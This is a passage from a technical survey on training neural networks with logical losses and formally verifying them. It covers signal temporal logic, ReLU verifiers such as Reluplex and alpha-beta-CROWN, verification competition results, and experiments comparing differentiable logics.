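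The claim that only the supremum will do has an exception. The uniqueness argument assumes that one statement either entails another or doesn't. Making entailment a matter of degree allows other quantifiers, but entailment is then no longer transitive. Capucci also tried keeping a separate degree of entailment at each input and integrating later, which fails because an integral over a region has no fixed relation to the value at one point. Capucci concludes in the paper that hyperdoctrines, the standard algebraic models of logics with quantifiers, are probably inadequate for this logic. However, in the abstract of a later talk, *A Second Taste of Quantitative Logic* (2025), Capucci promises a sketch of a hyperdoctrine built on a richer notion of order.

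Newer work still has this gap. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact link between a logical loss and a graded notion of satisfaction, but only for propositional specifications. These have no quantifiers, whereas robustness, which the paper gives as an example of a common specification, begins with "for every".

Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues, in *Quantifiers for Quantitative Logics in Coq*, describe a project to check the mathematics of these quantifiers by machine. The supremum alone doesn't satisfy them because, among several known fuzzy logics, only Gödel's has a sound and complete extension to quantifiers, and they reject it for gradient descent on the grounds that its connectives are not continuous. (Its minimum and maximum are continuous, but its implication and negation are not.) They have encoded the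 generalised means and set out to prove ten properties, including that the mean rises with $p$ and tends to the essential supremum. The essential supremum ignores sets of zero volume, but for a continuous loss on a box it equals the supremum. The work requires extending standard inequalities to functions with infinite values, and it has already exposed a bug in the library's power function. *Quantifiers for Differentiable Logics in Rocq* (2026), by the same group and one more author, still describes soundness and completeness as goals.

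### Signal temporal logic

"At every moment" is a quantifier over time. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, applies it to a trace, a list of states with the times at which someone recorded them. The logic assigns each formula a robustness value, which *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes as a degree of satisfaction or violation. The name is unfortunate, since this has little to do with the robustness of a classifier. Higher values are better, so the logical loss is the robustness with its sign changed. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *GradSTL*, set out the rules:

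- "Speed below 50" has the value 50 minus the speed.
- "Not A" changes the sign of A.
- "A and B" is the minimum of the two values.
- "Always A" within a time window is the minimum of A over the recorded times in that window.
- "Eventually A" is the maximum over those times.
- "A until B" takes, for each recorded time, the minimum of B's value then and A's values up to then. The result is the highest of these minimums.

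If the speed limit is 50 and a trace has speeds of 40, 45 and 48, the margins are 10, 5 and 2. The robustness of "always below 50" is the smallest margin, 2, so the trace satisfies the limit and would still satisfy it if every reading rose by 1.9. If the last speed were 53, the robustness would be −3.

A trace provably satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. The proof is by induction on the formula, with comparisons as the base case. A minimum is positive exactly when every part is positive, a maximum is positive exactly when some part is, and negation reverses the sign. As in the logic of Varnai and Dimarogonas, a robustness of 0 doesn't determine whether the trace satisfies the formula, because the negated formula then also has robustness 0.

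The minimum and maximum pass a gradient only to the worst or best moment, so training tools often smooth them. Besides the connective of Varnai and Dimarogonas, a common choice is

$$\min\nolimits_\gamma(a, b) = -\gamma \ln\left(e^{-a/\gamma} + e^{-b/\gamma}\right),$$

which approaches the minimum as $\gamma$ shrinks to 0. For the margins 10, 5 and 2 it gives 1.95 with $\gamma = 1$ and −0.80 with $\gamma = 5$. In the second case the sign is wrong. This error is at least cautious, because the smoothed minimum is always below the true one. The smoothed maximum errs the other way. With $\gamma = 5$, "eventually above 50" gets +0.80 on the same trace, which never reaches 50.

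This smoothing is not idempotent, so repeating a reading changes the result. If every reading has a margin of 2 and $\gamma = 1$, the result is 0.90 for three readings and −0.30 for ten. A densely recorded stretch of a trace therefore counts for more than a sparse one. Averaging over time, as in Capucci's quantifier, would remove this effect but could hide a short violation.

### GradSTL

Earlier tools for training with STL left out parts of the language or assumed evenly spaced readings. Chevallier and colleagues handle the full language and any spacing by subtracting the elapsed time from the time window as they step through the trace. For "within 5 to 10 seconds, the value exceeds 20", the window starts as 5 to 10. If the second reading comes at 2.3 seconds, the window becomes 2.7 to 7.7. At 7.7 seconds it is −2.7 to 2.3, which contains 0, so the current reading counts.

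They defined the logic in the proof assistant Isabelle and generated the program from the definitions, which removes the risk of errors in hand-written code. Isabelle checked that the sign theorem holds in the limit as $\gamma$ goes to 0 and that the gradient formula is correct when $\gamma$ is positive. Training uses a positive $\gamma$, where the sign theorem gives no guarantee, so a user should recompute the final robustness without smoothing.

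The printed rule for "always" also lets elapsed time limit the result, because it tests whether a reading lies in the window by comparing the reading's robustness with the window's offset in seconds. If the speeds of 40, 45 and 48 come at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, the unsmoothed rule gives 0.2 instead of 2. If the middle speed is 70, the rule gives −0.1 instead of −20, and that speed receives no gradient. The soundness theorem still holds because it only requires the signs to be correct, and they are.

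Their case study plans a path for a medical robot. The robot has 50 seconds to leave its dock, spend 5 seconds at a cabinet and 5 at a patient's bedside, and return, while keeping to a speed limit and avoiding a desk, a chair and the bed. The initial path consisted of straight lines, with 50 unevenly spaced readings. After 500 optimisation steps, the path met the specification. The optimiser adjusted the points of this single path directly, so the result shows that the gradient is usable on a complicated nested formula, but it isn't evidence about a network producing good paths in new situations.

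### From one trace to all of them

The robustness of 2 is based only on the three readings, so the car could still have reached 55 between the second and the third. Chevallier and colleagues note that the choice of recording times can make a formula true or false for the same underlying motion. Extra knowledge can limit the possible speeds between readings. For example, if the readings are one second apart and the speed can't change by more than 5 per second, the car can't exceed 49 between readings of 45 and 48.

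The sign theorem also applies to only one trace at a time, while a controller produces a different trace for each starting position and each gust of wind. If the controller satisfies the formula on 1,000 new, independently drawn traces, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of traces from the same source. It could still fail on any particular unseen trace, and the estimate doesn't apply to different weather. Traces from training don't count towards the 1,000, because the optimiser has already fitted the controller to them.

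Daggitt and colleagues handle the simulated car in a crosswind without using traces. They prove by induction on the sequence of observations that the car stays on the road after any number of steps, as long as the wind and sensor errors stay within the stated limits and the network satisfies its condition on the last two position readings at each step. This reduces the "at every moment" requirement to a "for every input" one, so the only thing left to prove about the network is that it meets the condition for every pair of readings in a two-dimensional box.

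## What does symbolic verification establish, and at what cost?

The last step in proving the simulated car safe is to show that a claim holds for every pair of sensor readings in a box. Testing cannot prove this, but a verifier often can, because most verified networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$, so it is "on" when $z$ is positive and "off" when $z$ is negative. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the network is a linear function, and linear problems are easy to solve exactly.

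### One linear problem per pattern

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two ReLUs:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x - 0.5), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

The specification is that $y \le 0.6$ for every $x$ in the range. The two ReLUs have four on/off patterns, and each gives a linear problem:

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Inputs with this pattern | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
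| on | off | 0 to 0.5 | $x$ | 0.5 |
| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | $1 - x$ | 0.5 |
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | none | | |

The last pattern would need $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 0.5$ at once, so a solver can discard it without checking the output. The output stays below 0.6 in every other pattern, which proves the specification. If the limit were 0.4, the first row would contain counterexamples, such as $x = 0.45$.

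A network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ on/off patterns, so a verifier can't list them all. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) delays choosing between "on" and "off" for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. The solver gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and at first it doesn't require the output to be correct for the input. In the example it might try $x = 0.7$, $h_1 = 0.7$ and $h_2 = 0$, which gives $y = 0.7$ and looks like a counterexample. But $h_2$ should be 0.2, and correcting it lowers $y$ to 0.3. The solver keeps making such corrections and only occasionally has to split a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases. In the paper's experiments, it could ignore many of the ReLUs altogether.

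*DeepSafe* (2017), a method for checking robustness that uses Reluplex, describes Reluplex as both sound and complete. Reluplex never gives a wrong result, at least in theory, and with enough time it decides every query it accepts. Marabou, the verifier used in many of the experiments above, is the successor to Reluplex.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Most of today's fastest verifiers start with a rough bound on the output and refine it only if necessary. The simplest bound treats each ReLU separately. In the example, $h_1$ is at most 1 and $h_2$ is at least 0, so $y$ is at most 1. This bound is too weak to prove the limit of 0.6, because it combines the value of $h_1$ at $x = 1$ with a value that $h_2$ takes only when $x \le 0.5$.

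Linear bound propagation keeps track of how both ReLUs depend on $x$. Between −1 and 1, $h_1$ never rises above the line $(x+1)/2$, and $h_2$ never falls below the line $\alpha(x - 0.5)$ for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Therefore

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} - 2\alpha(x - 0.5).$$

Every choice of $\alpha$ gives a valid bound, but some are much tighter than others. Over the whole range, the bound is 3 for $\alpha = 1$, 1 for $\alpha = 0$ and 0.75 for $\alpha = 0.25$. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for good values of these slopes. Here the best possible bound is 0.75, which still isn't tight enough.

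The verifier then branches on whether $h_1$ is on. If $h_1$ is off, $y$ is at most 0. If $h_1$ is on, $h_1 = x$, and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives $y \le x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. Both bounds are below 0.6, so the proof is complete without splitting on $h_2$. On a real network the verifier repeats this many times, dropping every branch whose bound proves the property and splitting the rest. This approach is fast largely because a graphics processor can bound large batches of branches at once.

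### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

A set of test problems by Edoardo Manino shows why verification is difficult. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how he turns logical formulas into networks. Each formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three variables to have the truth value the clause specifies for it. The network has one ReLU per clause and two per variable, and an input meets the output conditions exactly when it encodes a solution of the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every formula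 of this kind quickly, which no known algorithm does.

The hardness result concerns the worst case as networks grow, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. In the 2026 competition, four verifiers solved all 100 of Manino's problems, which had up to 100 variables and a time limit of about 100 seconds each. But unless P = NP, no complete method runs in polynomial time on every problem. Each additional ReLU that the bounds leave undecided can double the work, so faster hardware lets a verifier handle only a few more.

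A counterexample showing that a network violates its specification is always short and quick to check, but nobody knows how to write a short proof for every specification that holds.

### ACAS Xu

The standard example is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, so each network has about $10^{90}$ possible activation patterns. Each network takes five inputs and outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

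Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires a "clear of conflict" advisory whenever the intruder is far enough away. The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, 186 problems in total. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 the competition's time limit was 116 seconds, and three verifiers solved all 186 problems.

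The verifiers proved the property in 139 of the solved cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, so "solved" does not mean that the networks are safe.

The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the same competition, suggest how much branching contributes. SuperSimple runs PGD to look for a counterexample, then computes linear bounds without branching, first with simple slopes and then with optimised ones. It found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs. ACAS Xu also suits branching because its input box has only five dimensions, few enough for a verifier to split the inputs themselves.

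### Competition results

The 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in its regular track. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won the year before, when it solved 2,575 problems from a smaller set, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. These are its 2026 results on some of the benchmarks:

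| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
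| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

The sentence classifiers are tiny and account for almost a third of all the problems. Without them, the overall share falls from 94% to 91%. The rows for VGG-16 and the vision transformers show that size alone does not predict difficulty well. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which presumably leaves few ReLUs undecided. The transformers are small but contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

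None of these shares is an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on a typical image. For TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and the transformers, the benchmark's proposers removed the images that a simple bound could verify.

A 2026 benchmark gives a better idea of how much computation verification takes. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained with methods meant to make verification easier, using 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It settled 95% of the 60,000 cases. The remaining 2,994 timed out, using almost 35 days of computation without producing an answer. For one network, 14% of the images timed out. Kaulen's benchmark consists of 60 of these cases, chosen to include many hard ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 63% of them in the competition.

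### Counting the violations

A verifier reports a specification as false whether one input violates it or half of them do. Quantitative verification instead estimates how many inputs violate it.

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) presents NPAQ, a tool for binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. NPAQ translates the network and the property into one logical formula, so that counting the violations means counting the formula's solutions. Since exact counting is intractable in general, NPAQ uses an approximate counter. The counter adds random parity conditions, each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions, until there are few enough to list. If 50 solutions remain after ten conditions, the estimate is $50 \times 2^{10} = 51{,}200$. With the settings used in the experiments,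 the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with a probability of at least 80%. The largest networks tested had about 50,000 parameters.

PROVERO, which Baluta, Chua and colleagues presented in *Scalable Quantitative Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), only needs to run the network on random inputs. The user chooses a threshold $\theta$, a gap $\eta$ and an error probability $\delta$. The tool decides whether the share of inputs that violate the specification is at most $\theta$ or above $\theta + \eta$, and is wrong with probability at most $\delta$. The number of runs depends on these settings and the true share, but not on the size of the network, so PROVERO could certify large image classifiers on which the verifiers of the time reached no conclusion.

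The number of random tests needed depends on how rare violations must be. If 4,603 random inputs all satisfy the property, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs violate it. Lowering that bound to 1 in a million at the same confidence takes about 4.6 million inputs.

More recent tools use conformal prediction. They run the network on a sample of inputs and use the spread of the results to compute a region that contains the output for a new random input with a chosen probability. Two entries in the 2026 competition, NNV and its successor n2v, include such a method alongside their exact ones. NNV's developers say the conformal method scales better to large networks and inputs but can give only probabilistic guarantees.

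Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks: A Probabilistic and Practical Approach*, argue that robustness should be specified as a probability. In their view, worst-case robustness is so strong that practical networks are unlikely to satisfy it, and real inputs come from a non-adversarial distribution. They would require a network to be robust with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ over that distribution. Their algorithm first computes a region that is certain to contain all the violations and then concentrates its samples there, which greatly reduces the computation needed to measure rare violations.

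But the rare inputs may be the ones that matter. If one encounter in 10,000 is a close head-on approach, a collision-avoidance network that gives the wrong advice only in those encounters is still right 99.99% of the time. Testing the network only on dangerous encounters helps, but someone has to decide which encounters count as dangerous and how often each kind occurs, and the guarantee is only as good as those decisions. A specification such as "never advise 'clear of conflict' in this region" doesn't need any frequencies. The argument of Mangal and colleagues is persuasive for a component that makes many low-stakes decisions on inputs that engineers can sample, because there the failure rate determines the harm.

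### What a proof leaves open

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but the network runs on rounded ones, so its output can depend on the machine and the order of the additions. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the 2025 competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to $10^{-6}$. The number of answers counted as wrong rose from 62 to 495, because each newly accepted counterexample made other tools' claimed proofs count as errors. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only within a tolerance still earns points but can't overturn a proof. An engineer can avoid most borderline cases by proving the property with a margin larger than the rounding error, if there is a reliable bound on that error.

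Verifiers can also have bugs that lead them to report false proofs. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers constructed so that PGD would not find them. On its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN received one penalty and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, received eight. A false proof can go unnoticed when nobody knows the right answer. ACT, a third tool, reported proofs for all 200 problems in a vision transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. That may be a real advance, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

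Vibecheck came second overall without a penalty, but trust is a concern for a different reason: its developers produced the code with an AI coding assistant in two months. One way to address trust in all of these tools is to require a proof certificate that a much simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

Even a correct proof shows only that the network satisfies the formula, and the formula may be wrong. If a training image has the wrong label, a verifier can prove that the network assigns that label to every input in the box around the image.

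### From metres to network inputs

Translating formulas can also introduce errors. Engineers think in metres and seconds, but a network usually receives rescaled numbers without units. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the physical quantities with proofs about the network's inputs. Verifiers can't analyse arbitrary conversion code, and proof assistants can't handle large networks.

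Their language, Vehicle, lets the engineer write the specification in the original units, together with the conversion. For the car in the crosswind, the conversion maps the current and previous position readings from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1. The compiler then produces three things from the same text:

- For training, it produces a loss function in DL2 or one of four fuzzy logics.
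- For Marabou, it rewrites everything in terms of the network's own inputs and output. Readings within 3.25 metres of the centre become inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$ between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the condition on the output $y$ becomes $2.75 < y + 16x_0 - 8x_1 < 5.25$. There are two queries, one for each way of breaking it.
- For the proof assistant Agda, it exports the specification as a fact that the proof about the car can use.

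Nobody could tell from the number 5.25 that the query is about a car, and someone who wrote it by hand could easily make a mistake.

The proof in Agda shows why this condition is enough. Let $e$ be the quantity that the network must keep below 1.25 in absolute value, namely its output plus twice the current reading minus the previous one. Substituting this into the equations of the car's motion cancels the old position and velocity and leaves

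$$\text{next position} = \text{change in wind} - 2 \times \text{current sensor error} + \text{previous sensor error} + e.$$

The wind changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25, so the next position is less than $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3$ metres from the centre, which keeps the car on the 6-metre-wide road. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres, so the same argument applies at the next step.

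Vehicle stores Marabou's result with a fingerprint of the network file rather than loading the network's weights into Agda. Agda rejects the proof if the file has changed, for instance after retraining. Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that the loss and the queries express the same property in a general sense, but they haven't proved the export to Agda correct. The final theorem also depends on the assumptions that Marabou has no bugs and that the network's arithmetic is exact.

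Vehicle can verify only what Marabou can. Vehicle reports an error if a specification contains nonlinear conditions or mixes "for every" with "there is", as in "for every position there is a safe steering angle". Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy scenario. A real controller would have to handle more complicated dynamics, reach its destination and avoid obstacles.

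## Do networks trained with logical losses pass verification?

Three figures describe a network after property-driven training. Prediction accuracy is the share of test images the network classifies correctly. The survival rate is the share of images for which an adversarial search finds no violation of the specification in the box around the image. The proved rate is the share for which a verifier proves that no violation exists. If the verifier is sound, an image with a proof survives every attack, so the proved rate can't exceed the survival rate on the same images. The difference consists of images where the search missed a violation and images where the verifier couldn't decide in time.

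Training with logical losses has raised the survival rate in most experiments so far. The proved rate is often much lower, and in some experiments it is zero.

### Training for one property and verifying another

The property with the best proof results is not always the best one to train on. Casadio and colleagues trained small classifiers with DL2 losses for three kinds of robustness, using boxes with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The first kind requires the score of the right class to exceed 0.52 throughout the box. Standard robustness allows the outputs to move by at most 10, and Lipschitz robustness by at most 10 times the change in the input. Each network had one hidden layer of 30 neurons, and they used Marabou to check 200 test images. The table gives the proved rates.

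| Trained for | Clothing: right class first | Clothing: standard robustness | Traffic signs: right class first | Traffic signs: standard robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Right class above 0.52 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Standard robustness | 2.0% | 65.8% | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Lipschitz robustness | 34.0% | 100% | 4.5% | 97.0% |

Marabou couldn't prove Lipschitz robustness for any image on any network, but training for it gave the best results on everything else. Casadio and colleagues conclude that one should train for a stronger property than the one to be proved. A large safety margin may explain the result. Inputs in the box change by at most 0.1, so the Lipschitz condition limits output movement to $10 \times 0.1 = 1$, a tenth of what standard robustness allows. The experiment doesn't include a network trained directly to keep the movement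 below 1, which would show whether the Lipschitz form matters beyond that margin.

The threshold of 0.52 barely helped. An output above 0.52 is guaranteed to be the largest only if the outputs are probabilities. Because Marabou couldn't handle the softmax, Casadio and colleagues had replaced it with scores clamped between −100 and 100. If the training loss used these scores too, a score above 0.52 wasn't necessarily the largest, which may explain the poor result.

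### How much the weight λ matters

A comparison of logics also depends on the weight $\lambda$ of the logical loss. Doubling a logical loss has the same effect on the objective as doubling $\lambda$, so two logics with different scales have different effective weights under the same $\lambda$.

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, dealt with this by training each logic many times with values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 10. They checked the rules only at data points, without adversarial search or a verifier. One rule for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, required pictures that might show a cat to score higher for "dog" than for "frog", and similarly for the other classes. The best $\lambda$ for this rule was 0.4 with DL2 and 10 with product logic's matching implication. Results rose and fell irregularly as $\lambda$ grew, so they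 were unpredictable at untested values. With a badly chosen $\lambda$, Gödel's implication, which should do poorly in theory, could even outperform those that should do best. They also chose $\lambda$ by the same combined score they reported, which tends to favour logics whose results fluctuate a lot.

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, replaced the compute-intensive search over $\lambda$ with GradNorm, which adjusts the weights of the two losses during training so that both improve at similar rates. They also used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. These changes made the comparison fairer, but the ranking of the logics still depended on the task.

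In three publications, the same researchers tested Fischer and colleagues' rule, this time on groups of related traffic signs. Under this rule, the total probability of each group of classes must be close to 0 or 1. The third set of results comes from Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan's *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, a short 2024 doctoral symposium paper. The table gives the share of cases that met the rule. The 2023 figures are for data points, and those in the last column are for inputs found by an attack.

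| Logic | 2023 preview | Symposium paper | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 22.2% | 63.6% |
| DL2 | 77.3% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| Gödel | 74.2% | 99.4% | 93.6% |
| Łukasiewicz | 78.4% | 74.5% | 94.2% |
| Product | 77.6% | 79.8% | 92.8% |
| Yager | 76.5% | 90.1% | 93.1% |

Every logic beat ordinary training in all three experiments, but the rankings changed: Łukasiewicz logic came first, last and first, while Gödel logic came last, first and second. The experiments differ in more than the choice of $\lambda$, so they don't isolate its effect. Still, the results make it hard to believe that one logic is best, and Flinkow and colleagues suggest studying which constraints need which properties instead. Shadow-lifting didn't predict the winner, since product logic, the only one of the four fuzzy logics with this property, never came first.

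Choosing a network by these figures alone can favour one that predicts poorly. In the symposium experiment, prediction accuracy fell from 57% to between 28% and 35%, whereas in the 2024 study it stayed near 98%. For the 2024 version of the CIFAR-10 rule, the network trained with Łukasiewicz's logic had a survival rate of 97.1% but an accuracy of only 18.7%, compared with 62.8% for the network trained without a logical loss. The DL2 network's survival rate was lower, at 61.7%, but its accuracy rose to 65.5%.

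### Surviving an attack without being robust

The 2024 study also used Marabou. Flinkow and colleagues trained small networks to keep the logit of the right class at 3 or more within 0.4 of each MNIST image. After training with DL2 or with a fuzzy comparison, the survival rate was 100%. They then gave Marabou 500 test images, with a limit of 30 seconds each:

| Result at radius 0.4 | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
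|---|---|---|
| Proved | 73 | 27 |
| Counterexample found | 283 | 266 |
| Timed out | 144 | 207 |

The reported proof rates of 20.5% and 9.2% leave out timeouts. As shares of all 500 images, the rates are 14.6% and 5.4%. For more than half of the images, Marabou found a violation that the attack had missed.

Training with DL2 still helped at smaller radii. Within a radius of 0.1, Marabou proved the property for 495 images on the network trained with DL2, compared with 195 on the baseline. At 0.2, half the training radius, the figures were 384 and 3. An engineer who needs a proof at some radius might therefore train with a larger one, although the experiment doesn't compare this with training at the smaller radius.

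Flinkow and colleagues point out that an attack can fail because its parameters were badly chosen, not only because the network is robust. It can probably also fail because of the loss that guides it, since DL2's loss is flat wherever the formula holds. A network trained and attacked with this same loss can therefore look secure even if it isn't.

In their 2026 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues therefore attacked most networks twice, once with the loss used to train the network and once with the loss of Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), a differentiable logic that they proposed in the same year. QLL's "and" is a smooth version of the maximum and keeps a nonzero gradient after the formula becomes true. The next table shows the results for MNIST, where the right class must keep the largest logit within a radius of 0.2. "STL" stands for the connective that Varnai and Dimarogonas designed for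 signal temporal logic. The figures are averages over five random seeds, ± one standard deviation.

| Training | Accuracy | Survives own loss | Survives QLL loss | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 97.6% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6% | 92.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Product | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
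| Yager | 97.5% | 93.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4 ± 34.0% | 23.1 ± 20.3% | 10.4 ± 21.6% | 26.4 ± 32.8% |
| STL | 97.7% | 68.5 ± 34.9% | 8.2 ± 3.4% | 0.0% | 4.0 ± 6.2% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7 ± 4.0% | 67.8 ± 4.0% | 46.0 ± 23.2% | 30.0 ± 28.8% |

The network trained with Gödel's logic looks the safest when attacked with its own loss, surviving on 94.7% of images, but the QLL attack breaks it on almost every image. Marabou's results are consistent with the QLL attack. It verified none of the images and found counterexamples for all but 0.4%, which it left undecided. The high survival rate therefore comes from a weak attack, and Gödel training left the network about as fragile as the baseline. Survival rates for different logics are comparable only if they are measured with the same strong attack.

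### Quantitative Linear Logic compared with the other logics

The 2026 experiments also used Fashion-MNIST and a new set of 340 photographs of dice. Each photograph shows three faces of a die, and the network must name them. Opposite faces are never visible together, so one rule forbids predicting both faces of an opposite pair. A stricter rule requires exactly one face from each pair.

The networks had two small convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Flinkow and colleagues kept the gradient of the logical loss at half the size of that of the prediction loss and didn't tune any logic separately. Even with Marabou limited to 30 seconds per image, verification took almost nine days of computing time, compared with less than four for training.

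The proved rates below are for QLL with hardness $p = 5$ and STL with the corresponding setting $\nu = 5$. Increasing either parameter brings the connectives closer to the exact minimum and maximum.

| Specification | Data and radius | Prediction only | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right logit above a threshold | MNIST, 0.1 | 2.0 ± 1.9% | 24.2 ± 10.3% | 93.4 ± 9.4% | 93.4 ± 9.4% |
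| Right logit above a threshold | Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 0.0% | 15.2 ± 9.3% | 99.0 ± 1.0% | 99.0 ± 1.0% |
| Right logit largest | MNIST, 0.2 | 0.0% | 10.4 ± 21.6% | 0.0% | 46.0 ± 23.2% |
| Right logit largest | Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.2 ± 9.6% |
| Clothing and footwear kept apart | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 19.0% | 31.0 ± 19.0% | 25.8 ± 11.9% | 87.2 ± 12.3% |
| Never both opposite faces | Dice, 4/255 | 12.4 ± 12.1% | 13.5 ± 16.2% | 73.5 ± 19.0% | 69.7 ± 17.4% |
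| Exactly one of each opposite pair | Dice, 4/255 | 6.2 ± 6.2% | 3.2 ± 3.0% | 10.6 ± 9.1% | 14.7 ± 10.3% |

For the clothing and footwear rule, the paper's introduction gives QLL's rate at $p = 1$, which is 97.4%, instead of the 87.2% at $p = 5$. The rates for $p = 2$ and $p = 10$ are 90.4% and 88.0%. STL also had four settings for this rule and never exceeded 28.4%, so QLL's lead doesn't depend on picking the best setting. At $p = 1$, QLL's accuracy was 84.4%, three percentage points below the baseline.

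STL and QLL tie on the threshold rule because they give the same loss for it. The rule is a single comparison without any "and", so both logics translate it to the threshold minus the logit.

Flinkow and colleagues overstate QLL's advantage when they write that it consistently performs better than any other logic. Besides the tie, STL is slightly ahead on the rule against opposite faces at the settings in the table. With the best setting for each, QLL reaches 82.9% and STL 82.4%, which is no real difference.

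### How reliable is the lead?

Five runs is a small sample when results vary this much. DL2's average of 10.4% with a standard deviation of 21.6 is possible only if one run had a proved rate of about 49% and the other four averaged less than 1%. So DL2 usually failed on this task, but in one run it did slightly better than QLL's average. For the stricter dice rule, QLL and STL differ by 4.1 percentage points, or about three images in a test set of 68. That gap could easily be chance. So could QLL's lead over the baseline on this rule, but its lead on the clothing and footwear rule is much too large to be chance.

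A proof counts only if Marabou finishes it within 30 seconds, so if two networks are equally robust, the one that is easier to analyse gets the higher proved rate. QLL would still lead if we counted every undecided image in favour of DL2 and none in favour of QLL, though the gaps would shrink considerably. DL2 would then reach 36.8% on the MNIST rule about the largest logit, compared with QLL's 46.0%, and 67.6% on the clothing and footwear rule, compared with 87.2%. Ease of verification is also an advantage for an engineer who needs a proof.

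The attack narrows the uncertainty about QLL's own result. On the MNIST rule, Marabou proved 46.0% of the images it checked robust and left 30.0% undecided, so up to 76.0% could be robust. But the QLL attack found counterexamples for 32.2% of the test images, so at most 67.8% of those can be robust. If the checked images are typical of the test set, some of the undecided ones must have counterexamples, and the true rate is between 46% and 68%.

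A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison with ordinary adversarial training. For the rule that class $c$ has the largest logit, QLL's loss is

$$\frac{1}{p} \ln \sum_i e^{p(y_i - y_c)},$$

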